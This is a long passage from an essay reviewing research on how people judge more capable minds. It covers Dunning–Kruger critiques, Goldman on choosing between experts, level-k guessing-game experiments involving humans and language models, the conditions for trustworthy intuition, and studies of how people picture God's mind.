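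Carney and Harrigan recruited fifty students, each of whom brought a friend. Everyone named the emotions on 24 photographed faces, as a test of emotional sensitivity, and chose the missing panel in 28 cartoon strips, as a test of social sensitivity. The students also rated how sensitive their friends were. Overall, their ratings had no relation to the friends' test scores, but students who scored higher themselves made smaller errors. Their own scores accounted for about 7 per cent of the differences in accuracy for emotional sensitivity and 13 per cent for social sensitivity, though the result for emotional sensitivity narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. How well the students knew their friends made no detectable difference to their accuracy. Being good at reading faces also didn't help them judge how well a friend understood social situations.

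The students might have assumed that their friends were like themselves. Carney and Harrigan reply that the students did not know how sensitive they themselves were, because their self-descriptions were also unrelated to their scores.

### Does the statistical criticism matter here?

Kruger and Dunning's paper is best known for its result on self-assessment. Across four studies, people in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. This is called the *Dunning–Kruger effect*, and critics think statistics alone can produce much of it.

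*Regression to the mean* is one way that accurate self-judgments can look biased. Suppose two students each know enough to get 13 questions right on a typical day, and both know this. One has bad luck and gets 10, and the other has good luck and gets 16. If they both guess 13, the first seems to overrate herself by three points and the second to underrate himself by as much, although neither is wrong about their ability. A researcher who sorts students by score puts many of the unlucky ones in the bottom group and many of the lucky ones in the top group, so the bottom group looks overconfident and the top group looks modest.

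The other is the *better-than-average effect*, people's tendency to place themselves somewhat above the middle. If everyone claims the 65th percentile regardless of skill, someone at the 10th is wrong by 55 points and someone at the 89th by only 24. The two groups' first guesses in the grammar test, the 61st and the 70th percentile, are close to this. Social Science Space, a website about social research, illustrates the effect with Kruger and Dunning's logic test. Students in the lowest quarter got 10 of 20 questions right and those in the highest got 17, and both groups guessed about 14. The weak students were wrong by about four questions and the strong ones by about three, a small difference in self-knowledge.

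Dunning briefly answered the critics in a talk published as *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026). He said that other researchers have examined the effect using established methods for correcting for statistical noise. In the 1999 paper, Kruger and Dunning also found that improving people's skills helped them recognise the limits of their abilities, a result that noise does not obviously explain.

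Even if the critics are right about self-assessment, their criticism mostly doesn't apply to the grading experiment. Regression to the mean distorts results when a researcher uses the same test to sort people and to check their guesses. Kruger and Dunning sorted the graders by their scores on their own tests but measured how accurately they graded other people's, so bad luck on her own test could not make a student look like a bad grader. If anything, luck would have hidden part of the difference between the groups, because some students in the bottom group were better than their scores and some in the top group were worse. The better-than-average effect is irrelevant too, since nobody was grading herself. The experiment's main weakness is its small size. It had 36 graders with five tests each, and the difference between the two correlations was only just statistically significant.

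Errors of self-assessment still matter for recognising a more capable agent, because people have to compare the agent with themselves. In the same talk, Dunning described a new study of chess players, who believe on average that their ratings understate their true strength by up to 180 points. Suppose a player wrongly believes she is 180 points stronger than her rating, and correctly judges the strength of an opponent rated 400 points above her. She will treat the gap as 220 rating points. By the Elo formula, she will then expect to score about 22 points in a hundred games, but will actually score about 9.

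### A perfect paper that looks average

None of the studies so far reports accuracy separately for targets above the judge's own level. Heine and colleagues could calculate it because their judges and targets took the same tests, but Hedrih's account gives results only for all the targets together. Kruger and Dunning calculated one correlation per grader across all five tests.

Dunning's later work deals more directly with how people judge someone more capable. SmartPlanet's *Q&A*, an interview with him, describes experiments in which people took a logical reasoning test and then estimated the scores of other students, which ranged from the very worst to perfect. Nearly everyone recognised the poor performers, such as a student who got 4 out of 20. But on average they thought that a student with a perfect 20 had got 12 or 13 right. Offers of up to $50 for correct estimates did not improve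 their accuracy. Anyone who would have missed even one question was judging a better performer when they estimated the perfect score. Dunning gave no sample sizes in the interview.

Dunning's explanation is that people compare an answer with their own and call it wrong when the two differ. To estimate how much this could account for, suppose that each question has five options and that a judge who would get 13 of the 20 questions right uses her own answers as the answer key.

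- *A perfect paper* agrees with her on the 13 questions she got right and on none of the others, so she gives it 13.
- *A paper with 4 right answers* shares about 2.6 right answers with hers (4 × 13/20). Both are wrong on about 5.6 questions (16 × 7/20), and a quarter of the time they have chosen the same wrong option, which adds 1.4. She gives it 4.

The judge's score of 13 is assumed, but it is realistic for students whose average scores on a similar test ranged from 10 in the lowest quarter to 17 in the highest. The second calculation treats every question as equally hard. If the weak student's four right answers were all to easy questions that the judge also got right, she would give the paper nearly 6. In either case, her estimate is close for the weak student but seven points too low for the student with a perfect score.

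A judge who marks papers this way gives the highest mark, 20, to a paper whose answers all match her own, including her mistakes. She therefore ranks the person who wrote it above someone who answered every question correctly. A judge with different gaps in her knowledge would rank a different person first. This would explain why, as Dunning also reports, people agree about who the poor performers are but not about who is best.

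The scoring scale and guesswork could explain part of the result. Twenty is the highest possible score, so every error about a perfect paper is an underestimate, and people who are unsure tend to guess near the middle. But unsure people should then also have overrated the student with four right answers, and according to Dunning they didn't. Separating the two explanations properly would require a test in which each judge rates people who scored just above and just below them.

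Dunning (2015), in *On Identifying Human Capital*, argues that firms have trouble recognising their best people. They can't always solve the problem by asking more employees, because too few may see which idea is best. If most people give the same wrong answer to a hard question, the right answer will lose a vote.

A judge who marks someone else's test against her own answers has no better method. She can check very little on a multiple-choice test, unlike a checkmate. If a person who got every question right could explain his answers, she might give up some of her own.

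### What a novice does not notice

Explanations help only if the listener can follow them, and sometimes she lacks the categories the expert is using. In a study that Dunning (2011) describes, first-year nursing students were filmed dressing a wound and then watched the video with an instructor. On average, the students saw about three mistakes that could have contaminated the wound, and the instructors saw more than six. The students caught 92 per cent of the glove errors that the instructors saw, but only 24 per cent of the errors with cleaning solutions and 15 per cent of those with swabs. They had evidently learned to watch the gloves, but a student who doesn't know that there is a right way to handle a swab has no reason to look at it.

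Dunning calls such gaps *unknown unknowns*, things people don't know that they don't know. He and Deanna Caputo planted flaws in the methods of four studies and sent them to graduate students in psychology to criticise. Students who missed more flaws did not rate their own performance any lower, which is understandable, since they couldn't take into account flaws they hadn't noticed.

Weaker players can also miss a move's merits. When Stockfish pushed its pawn, the club player saw a pawn move on a side of the board where nothing was going on, and could say only that it looked odd. A master might have seen that the move took a square away from the club player's knight, and would then have asked whether the knight was going to need that square. He could still have been unsure whether the move was good, but he would have known what that depended on.

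Knowledge seems to help people most in rejecting false claims. In his talk, Dunning described showing one group scientific statements and another group the same statements reversed, such as "fat contains more calories than alcohol" and "alcohol contains more calories than fat". If people had no bias, each pair would average 50 per cent "true" answers, but most averaged well above that. People who knew more science were somewhat better at accepting the true statements and much better at rejecting the false ones. A novice who listens to two experts therefore risks finding both convincing.

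### Choosing between two experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks what a novice can reasonably do when two experts contradict each other and she can't judge the matter herself. He traces the problem to Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether a non-doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman defines an expert as someone with many true beliefs in a domain and the skill to find true answers to new questions, so being slightly more accurate than everyone else is not enough.

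The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert must be blind, because she lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman agrees that she lacks them, but says she may have her own reasons for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than another's, and he examines where she could get such evidence.

A layperson could listen to two experts who disagree argue with each other. Much of what they say will be *esoteric*, meaning that she can't tell whether it is true, either because she doesn't understand the terms or because she has no way to check the claim. She can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise. Researchers have two AI systems argue before a lay judge in much the same hope. But the layperson can't tell whether the experts' answers are good. How quickly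 and easily an expert replies is an even less reliable sign, since experienced debaters and well-coached witnesses reply that way regardless of what they know.

Or she could count how many other experts take each side. Goldman shows with probabilities why this can fail. Let H be the disputed claim and X and Y two experts who believe it. How far their agreement should move her depends on how much likelier it is if H is true than if H is false:

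P(X and Y believe H, if H is true) / P(X and Y believe H, if H is false)

= [P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)]

Suppose an expert, X, believes H with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. The first ratio is then 4, and a novice who was 50 per cent confident in H should become 80 per cent confident. If a second expert, Y, is equally reliable and reached the same belief independently, the second ratio is also 4, the product is 16, and her confidence should rise to 94 per cent. But if Y believes whatever X believes, the second ratio is 1 and she should stay at 80 per cent. The second ratio is also 1 if Y follows X only 40 per cent of the time, as long as he is no more likely to do so when X is right. So three independent experts as reliable as X, with a combined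 ratio of 64, provide stronger evidence than a guru and ninety-nine disciples who believe whatever he does, whose combined ratio is still 4.

The philosopher David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions does not hold in general and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower can provide evidence in at least one way. The calculation takes X's reliability as known, but a novice usually doesn't know it. If Y is a careful person who chose X as her teacher after watching him work for years, her choice gives the novice evidence about X's reliability. This doesn't justify simply counting experts, because the novice would have to know how the followers chose.

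Degrees and professional licences also reflect agreement among experts, because established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. A credential is therefore good evidence of expertise only if the experts in that field have real expertise themselves. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had many credentials but very doubtful expertise.

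Evidence of bias is often easier for a novice to find. Goldman reports a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies did. If only one of two experts has a financial interest in the answer, it is reasonable to trust the other more. Often both have one, though, and a bias shared by a whole discipline is very hard for outsiders to detect.

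Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence a novice has for judging experts. A novice can check some of an expert's past answers even if she couldn't have worked them out herself, because a claim that only experts can assess at one time may later become obvious to anyone. Only an astronomer can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Likewise, the owner of a broken air conditioner doesn't know what is wrong with it, but she can tell whether it works after the repair. Lucky guesses are unlikely when there are thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor chooses one drug from all those available. Once the novice has found a few real experts this way, she can also give some credit to the people they have trained and recommended.

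An Elo rating is an unusually good track record because it accounts for the strength of the opponents. Most track records don't adjust for difficulty. A surgeon who accepts only healthy patients will lose fewer of them than a better surgeon who takes desperate cases, and only someone with medical knowledge can tell which cases were desperate. Many novices can't get a track record at all. Goldman gives the example of a juror who has to decide between two expert witnesses and can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each has been right.

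## Experiments with opponents who reason further ahead

In a game, an opponent's choice depends on what he expects the player to do. To predict him, she has to work out what he expects of her, and perhaps what he thinks she expects of him. Economists have designed games in which they can count these steps of reasoning, and have studied what people do when they believe an opponent takes more of them.

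### A game with countable steps

In a *p-beauty contest*, each player picks a number from 0 to 100 without seeing the other choices. The player closest to p times the average wins, and p is usually two-thirds. The name comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who imagined a newspaper competition in which readers choose the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs and win by matching the most popular choice. To win, a reader should pick the faces she expects other readers to pick, even if she finds others prettier.

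*Level-k reasoning* is a model in which each player thinks a limited number of steps and best responds to players who think one step fewer. A level-0 player picks at random, so level-0 players average 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks two-thirds of 50, a level-2 player picks two-thirds of that, and so on:

level 0: 50

level 1: 50 × 2/3 ≈ 33

level 2: 50 × (2/3)² ≈ 22

level 3: 50 × (2/3)³ ≈ 15

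This ignores the effect of a player's own number on the average, which is small in a large group. The numbers approach zero as the steps continue. If everyone picks zero, nobody can do better by changing only her own number, so everyone picking zero is the game's *Nash equilibrium*. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) reports that people most often guess around 22 to 33, and that experts in game theory come closer to zero.

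When only two people play the game of guessing two-thirds of the average, the lower number always wins because it is always closer to the target. A player who sees that zero can't lose doesn't need to predict her opponent's choice, but with three or more players she does need to predict what the others will choose.

### What a shallower player can't work out

Suppose the club player can take only two steps. She works out that a level-1 player will choose 33, so she chooses 22. To beat someone who takes three steps, she would have to predict his 15 and choose 10. But to predict 15, she would have to see that it is the reply to her own 22, and that is a third step, which a two-step player by definition cannot take. Her inability to predict him is a small-scale example of Vinge's principle.

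The guessing game, however, is simple enough that a player can use a pattern instead of simulating each step of her opponent's reasoning. Once she notices that each step multiplies the last number by two-thirds, she can calculate the choice of a player who thinks ten steps ahead, or see that the sequence approaches zero.

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) describes a game where this shortcut fails. Five players sit in a ring and each asks for between 1 and 20 points. A player gets what she asks for, plus 10 points if she asks for exactly 3 less than her left neighbour and 3 points if she asks for exactly 7 more than her right neighbour. The right choices for levels 0 to 9 are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. Someone who worked out the first four and continued the pattern would expect 8 next, but the right choice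 for level 4 is 18.

Even in the guessing game, a player who knows that the reasoning ends at zero still can't predict what a clever opponent will choose, because zero often loses. Suppose the opponent plays against two people who choose 33 and 22. If he chooses zero, the average is about 18 and the target, two-thirds of the average, is about 12, so 22 wins. He would have won with 15. A strong player judges how far the others will reason and goes one step further, so predicting his number requires knowing how far he expects them to reason.

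### Her own limit, or her opinion of the opponent

A player who chooses 22 may be unable to reason any further, or she may be able to reason all the way to zero but expect the others to choose 33. Alaoui and Penta (2017), in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, separate these two explanations. They call the largest number of steps a player can conceive of her *cognitive bound*, and distinguish it from the level at which she plays. Someone who understands five steps will play at level 3 if she expects her opponent to play at level 2. Her choice reveals her bound only when she thinks her opponent is good enough that she needs all five steps.

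Alaoui and Penta tested this on 180 students in Barcelona with a variant of the *11–20 game*. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 tokens and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one token less than her opponent gets at least 20 extra tokens, and if both ask for the same amount, each gets 10 extra. Someone who ignores the opponent would naturally ask for 20. A level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18, and so on down to 11, so each request above 11 corresponds to a single level.

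In their method, Ann first plays the game and asks for 17, which is level 3. She then gets a lesson in the theory of such games, which doesn't cover what people usually choose, and plays again against people who have not had the lesson. If she asked for 17 because she expected her opponent to ask for 18, the lesson gives her no reason to change. If she now asks for less, she had probably reasoned as many steps ahead as she could the first time.

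A large fraction of the students had run out of reasoning steps when they faced opponents they regarded as more sophisticated, rather than simply choosing the best reply to a stronger player. But a lesson in repeated reasoning may also suggest to students that the experimenters hope to see more of it, which could produce some of the same shift.

How far people think also depends on what they stand to gain. An earlier model, from *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014), treats a player as if she weighed the effort of another step of reasoning against its benefit. Higher stakes may make her think further, but they may also make her expect more of her opponent. To separate these effects, Alaoui and Penta raised the stakes for one player alone and had her play against a choice that her opponent had made in a low-stakes game with someone else. Any change in her choice must then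 come from her own thinking, since her opponent had no reason to think harder. Alaoui and Penta found that many students do take the opponent's incentives into account. People's predictions about a capable opponent therefore depend partly on whether he seems to have had any reason to think hard.

### Graduate students and random computers

In *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012) varied only what players knew about their opponents. They ran the two-thirds guessing game with 329 undergraduates in groups of eight, for a prize of $10. In one version, 91 undergraduates played each other. In another, 99 undergraduates each played against seven economics graduate students who had trained in such games and had already made their choices. The undergraduates chose lower numbers against the graduate students than against each other.

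In a third version, 85 students played against seven computers and knew that each would pick a number at random, which is level-0 play. The number that equals two-thirds of the expected average is about 32, slightly less than 33 because the student's own number counts too. The students' choices shifted the other way, towards less sophisticated play.

Agranov and colleagues also asked 54 students to choose eight numbers each, one for every mix of opponents from seven computers to seven graduates. On average, the students chose lower numbers as graduates replaced computers. But a little more than half of them seemed to choose at random whoever they faced, so the average drop came from the rest, who could reason at least one step and adjusted to their opponents.

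The standard level-k model and its close relatives don't explain how those students played against the graduates, because in these models no player believes that an opponent reasons further than she does. Agranov and colleagues have to add an assumption, such as that undergraduates place the graduates one level above themselves. The experiment shows that people expect lower numbers from someone they consider more capable, but not that they can work out which numbers that person will choose.

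Other experimenters have used computers similarly. Agranov and colleagues report that Giorgio Coricelli and Rosemarie Nagel scanned people's brains during the guessing game and found that some of them played differently against random computers than against people. Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford trained people in a two-person guessing game and paired them with computers that followed a known strategy. The trained players behaved as level-k theory predicts, so people can respond quite well to an artificial opponent if they know its strategy. These experiments don't test whether people can discover from play that an opponent is thinking further ahead than they are.

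Skill in one game also doesn't seem to carry over to another. Agranov and colleagues mention a study by Christoph Bühren and Björn Frank in which chess players played the guessing game and did about the same as everyone else. Some of them later estimated the winning numbers for players with different chess ratings, and their estimates were only slightly lower for the stronger players.

### Seventy-two students against ChatGPT and Claude

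*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) describes an April 2024 experiment in which 72 university students played a three-player contest twice, with p equal to two-thirds and a prize of £3. Each student played first against two other students, then against ChatGPT and Claude, two chatbots based on large language models. The students got no results until the whole experiment was over.

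The average choice was 29 against people and 23 against the models. Half of the students chose a lower number against the models, by 18 points on average, but more than a third chose a higher one, by about 7. Much of the overall difference came from students who chose zero: three (4.2 per cent) did so against people and eleven (15.3 per cent) against the models. Without the zeros, the average was 30.5 against people and 27.2 against the models.

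Barak and Costa-Gomes asked the students to explain their choices against the models. Of the eleven who chose zero, six wrote that the models would be able to reason their way to zero, or would know it from similar tasks. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero so that everyone could share the prize. This expectation is strange because the prize is £3 however the players divide it, so cooperation gains them nothing as a group. They could also share it equally by all choosing 25.

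Barak and Costa-Gomes had put the question to ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 two months earlier, and both models had chosen 50. Claude's answer described 50 as a reasonable guess at two-thirds of the average, which would be correct only if the average were 75. The models had played like level-0 players, and the students who expected perfect reasoning had badly overrated them.

It cost them nothing. If a student chooses x and both opponents choose 50, the average is (100 + x)/3 and the target is two-thirds of that, or (200 + 2x)/9:

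x = 0: the target is 22.2, which is 22.2 away from the student and 27.8 away from the models

x = 23: the target is 27.3, which is 4.3 away from the student and 22.7 away from the models

x = 49: the target is 33.1, which is 15.9 away from the student and 16.9 away from the models

Any number below 50 wins the whole prize, so a student who chose zero because she assumed the models reasoned perfectly earned as much as one who correctly predicted 50 and chose 33. The results gave her no reason to revise that assumption.

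Any lower number wins against two opponents who choose the same number, whether or not that number is 50. If they both choose zero, a player who also chooses zero shares the prize. So a student who expected the two chatbots to give the same answer could safely choose zero without knowing what that answer would be. But she would have lost with zero if one model had chosen 33 and the other 22, as in the earlier example. Overrating an opponent can make a player lose this game, and these students were lucky that zero worked against the opponents they overrated.

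The drop from 29 to 23 is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but every student faced people first and the models later, so some of it may come from practice. Agranov and colleagues cite a study by Roberto Weber in which choices fell over repeated rounds even without feedback. In three of the four sessions, the students had already played several similar contests before the one against people. In the other session, with 18 students, the contest against people came first. Without that session, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points and is no longer significant (p = 0.153), meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 15 per cent of the time. The evidence for a rise in zeros is slightly stronger, with an increase from 5.6 to 16.7 per cent in the remaining three sessions (p = 0.066). With only 54 students left, these results don't rule out an effect, but the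 evidence for it is weak.

Barak and Costa-Gomes also claim that students with high strategic ability were more likely to choose zero against the models. This may be true, but their figures for this group are too inconsistent to support it. They count 12 students who met all their conditions for high ability, one of which was choosing zero in a two-player contest, but then compare a group of 17 with the other 55. They report that 35.7 per cent of the group chose zero against the models, which is impossible for a group of either 12 or 17. They also attribute 36.4 per cent of the eleven zeros, or four students, to this group, but count six of its members among those who explained their zeros.

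### How language models actually play

The students' beliefs about the models were wrong in 2024, but they fit some later models better. Kim had 28 models play the two-thirds game 50 times each against three kinds of opponent: humans, other AI models, and AI models "like you". GPT-3.5 typically guessed 50 against all three, but 21 of the 28 models guessed lower against AI models than against humans. Those 21 typically guessed about 20 against humans, and 12 of them typically chose zero against AI models.

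Kim interprets this difference as self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that the models learned from their training text that the theoretical answer is zero but people usually guess well above it. Zhang and Sarkar point out that researchers have published results from such games for decades, and the training text presumably includes them. When Kim described the other AI models as "like you", the average guess fell by less than two more points.

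Language models did less well in other studies. Lu (2025), in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, found that agents built on them reasoned at levels 0 to 1, below what earlier experiments had found in people, although their choices moved towards zero with repeated play. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, also studied language models in the guessing game. Five models, including ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, repeated 16 classic experiments, according to HSE University's article *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*. The models chose numbers near zero when the description of their opponents mentioned a game theory conference, and much higher numbers when it mentioned first-year students. They still tended to choose too low and lose, because such low numbers win only if opponents reason further ahead than people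 did. The models also failed to find zero in the two-player game, where it can't lose.

Differences between the models and their instructions probably explain some of this disagreement. A person told only that she is playing "an AI" can't tell whether to expect 50, 20 or 0 without knowing which model it is and what it has been told about its opponents. Barak and Costa-Gomes told their models only that they faced two anonymous players, while the students knew exactly who their opponents were.

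Zhang and Sarkar tested depth more directly, with artificial opponents set at levels 0 to 9. Four recent models played the ring game and three others, including a modified 11–20 game. When the instructions indicated the opponent's level, three of the models made exactly the right choice in 71 to 93 per cent of trials, depending on the game. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in 41 to 54 per cent. Its individual steps were correct, but when it chose wrongly it had usually stopped one step short. Zhang and Sarkar say that earlier experiments of this kind target the depths that people reach, which are at most about four steps.

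The models did much worse when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. Even when those moves contained little randomness, accuracy ranged from less than 3 per cent in a bargaining game to 80–91 per cent in the 11–20 game. Against level-9 opponents, the models identified the opponent almost perfectly in their written reasoning but still played badly, choosing the level-0 move in 64 of 80 trials. Thinking many steps ahead and knowing how many steps the opponent will take are evidently different skills, and a player who has only the first can lose to someone who thinks far fewer steps ahead.

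People don't always change their play when language models join a game. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran three tournaments with more than 200 people, using a version of the game *Colonel Blotto*. In each match, two players each divided 100 campaign trips among nine states, and whoever made more trips to a state won it. The first tournament had only human entrants, the second added some language models, and the third had as many entries from models as from people. Participants could submit a different plan for each tournament but hardly changed their plans. People submitted the ten best plans in both tournaments that included models. In the third, people won an average of 4.63 states per match and the models 4.37.

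Dagaev and colleagues conclude that people treated the models much like human competitors, but a difference between the two games may matter more. In the guessing game, someone who thinks her opponents are cleverer knows to change her number in their direction, which is usually lower. In Colonel Blotto, she has no similar rule to follow. The simplest plan is to give every state 11 trips and one of them 12. A player who expects this can give up one state and send more trips than her opponent to most of the others, and a player who expects that can give up two. The plans that did consistently well concentrated on five states and kept only a few trips in each of the other four. Plans that concentrated on four states or fewer did somewhat better than the simplest ones in the first tournament, but had no reliable advantage over them in the two tournaments that included models. Someone could therefore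 have believed that the models were far better strategists than she was without knowing how to change her plan.

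## When intuition about a greater mind can be trusted

Most people who face a stronger opponent predict what it will do by intuition rather than calculation, and some intuitions are very good. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other experts whose quick decisions turn out well. The two expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they agree on most of the important points.

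### Two conditions for a good hunch

Kahneman and Klein treat intuition as recognition. Something in the situation matches a pattern in the expert's memory, and the memory supplies the answer. This can only work if the environment contains cues that reliably indicate what will happen next, and if the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found a range of cues. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

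Stock traders fail the first condition. If public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price, so traders have no reliable cue to learn, however long they trade. Long-term political forecasting is similar. Philip Tetlock found that experts predicted political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. An employer who hires by gut feeling faces a milder version of this problem because she never sees how the people she rejected would have done. The students who overrated ChatGPT and Claude in the guessing game would have won anyway, so the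 result would not have shown them their mistake.

How confident someone feels is a poor guide to whether their intuition is right. As a young army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were practically worthless, but he still felt that he could predict how candidates would do. Confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than how good it is, so weak but consistent evidence can make people very confident.

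### Which condition fails with a more capable agent

The club player's prediction that she will lose to Stockfish meets both conditions. Chess players regularly lose to much stronger opponents, and they learn the result of each game within hours.

Predicting the engine's moves is harder because she lacks practice. The moves are regular, since they depend closely on the position, and she gets immediate feedback on each guess. Kahneman and Klein cite estimates that chess masters need 10,000 hours to acquire their skill and learn to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. After that much practice she would predict many more of the engine's moves, but she would also be a far better player, as one would expect from Vinge's principle.

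A chess player gets poor feedback on whether a particular move was good. If her position collapses twenty moves after a pawn push, forty other moves, half of them her own, have also contributed. An explanation can replace some of this missing feedback. Players such as Fischer and Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters could not find on their own but could recognise as right when someone led them through the idea.

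With an AI system, both conditions can weaken over time. A user may spend months learning which questions a model gets wrong, and then the developer may replace it with a model that gets different questions wrong. Feedback about errors also becomes rarer as the system improves. If a user checks one answer in twenty and the system gets one in fifty wrong, she will catch, on average, one error per thousand answers. If the developer halves the error rate, she will catch one per two thousand, and may well conclude that she no longer needs to check.

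People may have excellent intuition about some parts of an AI system's work and poor intuition about others. A programmer who runs code a model has written finds out at once whether it works, but she may not find out for two years whether its design was sensible. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill *fractionated expertise*. Their example is auditors, who may be good at judging figures such as accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. Success at the first kind of task can make people too confident about the second.

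Nobody has had practice with an agent far beyond human ability in every domain, so the second condition fails completely, and we don't know whether the first holds. A formula can sometimes help where intuition is weak. In a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, mechanical predictions beat human judges in 63, roughly equalled them in 65 and did worse in 8. Much of the advantage came from consistency, since people often judge the same case differently on different days. But a formula needs a body of similar cases, like the game results behind Elo ratings, and forecasters have no such cases for unprecedented machines.

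### Remembering God as busy

People form expectations about greater minds even without practice. Research on religion provides some evidence about these expectations, because many people believe in a mind greater than any human's. Barrett and Keil (1996), in *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, compared what university students said about God with how they understood stories about God.

In the first experiment, 18 students completed both a questionnaire and a memory test. On the questionnaire, 17 agreed that God knows everything and can do several mental activities at once. For the memory test, they listened to eight stories of about a hundred words each and then said whether the stories had included particular information. In one story, a boy trapped in a river prays while God is answering another prayer elsewhere, and before long God moves a rock to free him. The students were asked whether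 the story had said that God had just finished answering the other prayer. It hadn't, but someone who imagines God handling prayers one at a time might remember that it had.

The students correctly answered 86.2 per cent of the questions about plain facts, but only 38.8 per cent of the questions designed to reveal whether they thought of God as human-like. They remembered God as moving about, or as unable to hear one sound over another.

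Another 15 students heard the same stories with a fictional supercomputer, Uncomp, in place of God. Its sensors covered the whole earth, it could read minds and do many things at once, and none of its parts moved. Fourteen of the students got every question right on a quiz about these facts, and the other missed one. Yet they then answered only 49.1 per cent of the questions about its supposed limits correctly, and some remembered it moving.

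The stories might simply have been hard to remember, so Barrett and Keil gave 81 new students printed copies to consult while they answered. Some read about God, some about Superman, and some about three invented beings called Mog, Beebo and Swek, with written descriptions of their powers. The scores below are each group's accuracy on the questions about limits, as a percentage of its accuracy on plain facts:

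Superman: 46

God, with an instruction to imagine God as radically different from a human: 56

God: 62

God, after a questionnaire about God's powers: 77

Mog, Beebo and Swek: 93

The first three groups did not differ reliably. In a final experiment, 13 students rewrote four stories each in their own words. Half of the 52 versions gave God a human limit that the original did not mention. For instance, in a story where a jet lands while God is listening to two birds, one student wrote that God couldn't hear the birds over the noise.

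### What is wrong with the recall method

The correct answer to every question about God's limits was "no", while almost half of the questions about plain facts had the answer "yes". A student who tended to agree with anything plausible would therefore have seemed to have a human-like idea of God. The rewriting experiment avoids this problem because nobody asked the students leading questions.

A more serious objection is that the stories themselves suggest a God with limits. If a narrator mentions that God was answering another prayer and helped the boy "before long", a reader will suppose that the other prayer caused the delay, since there seems to be no other reason to mention it. The reader may be following the narrator's hints rather than using her own idea of God.

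Barrett and Keil reply that students rarely made such mistakes about Mog, Beebo and Swek in the same stories. But those students could look up descriptions that ruled out the limits being tested. A fairer comparison is with the students who had just rated God on the same powers, who scored 77, against 93 for the first group. Some of that gap could reflect doubt that God has all these powers, since on average the students accepted only 80 per cent of them. Barrett and Keil found no link between accepting the powers and scoring well, but with 15 students they could easily have missed one.

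They also point out that telling students to think of God as radically different from a human did not help, and take this as evidence that the wording had little influence. But this result could equally mean that the wording determined the students' answers regardless of how they thought of God.

Many of the students in the first set of experiments were atheists or agnostics, whom Barrett and Keil asked to answer as if God existed. A human-like God in a story didn't contradict their beliefs. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about what believers think God is like, but much better evidence that people who can list a greater mind's powers often fail to take them into account when reading a story. People do better with time and a reminder. Someone imagining how a very capable machine would carry out a plan may make the same mistake, because they are also telling a story.

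### Children and the woman who knows everything

If people start from the human case and make exceptions, children should learn about human limits first and then wrongly apply them to everyone. Barrett and Richert proposed the opposite, that young children assume by default that minds are infallible, which prepares them well for the idea of God. Lane, Wellman and Evans tested both ideas on 56 children aged three to six in *Children's Understanding of Ordinary and Extraordinary Minds* (2010).

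The children saw that a crayon box contained marbles, then said what characters who had never looked inside would expect to find. The characters included the child's mother, God, a superhero with X-ray vision, and Mr Smart, who knew everything without having to look. Children younger than about four and a half mostly answered "marbles" for everyone, which fits Barrett and Richert's idea. But when the interviewer asked why God, Mr Smart or the superhero would think so, most of these children either said what was really in the box or gave an uninformative answer such as "because", so they may not have been thinking about anyone's mind.

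Children's answers are most revealing at the age when they first understand that people can be wrong. Of the 17 children between about four and a half and five, 11 said that God would wrongly expect crayons, and the same number said this of Mr Smart. By about five, most children said that God and Mr Smart would be right and their mothers would be wrong. However, Lane and colleagues chose the age boundaries after looking at the data, and 11 out of 17 is not clearly different from chance. The pattern was stronger in a second task, about a toy frog in a dark box. Of the 20 children in the middle age group, 17 thought God would not know the frog was there, and 14 thought the same of Mr Smart.

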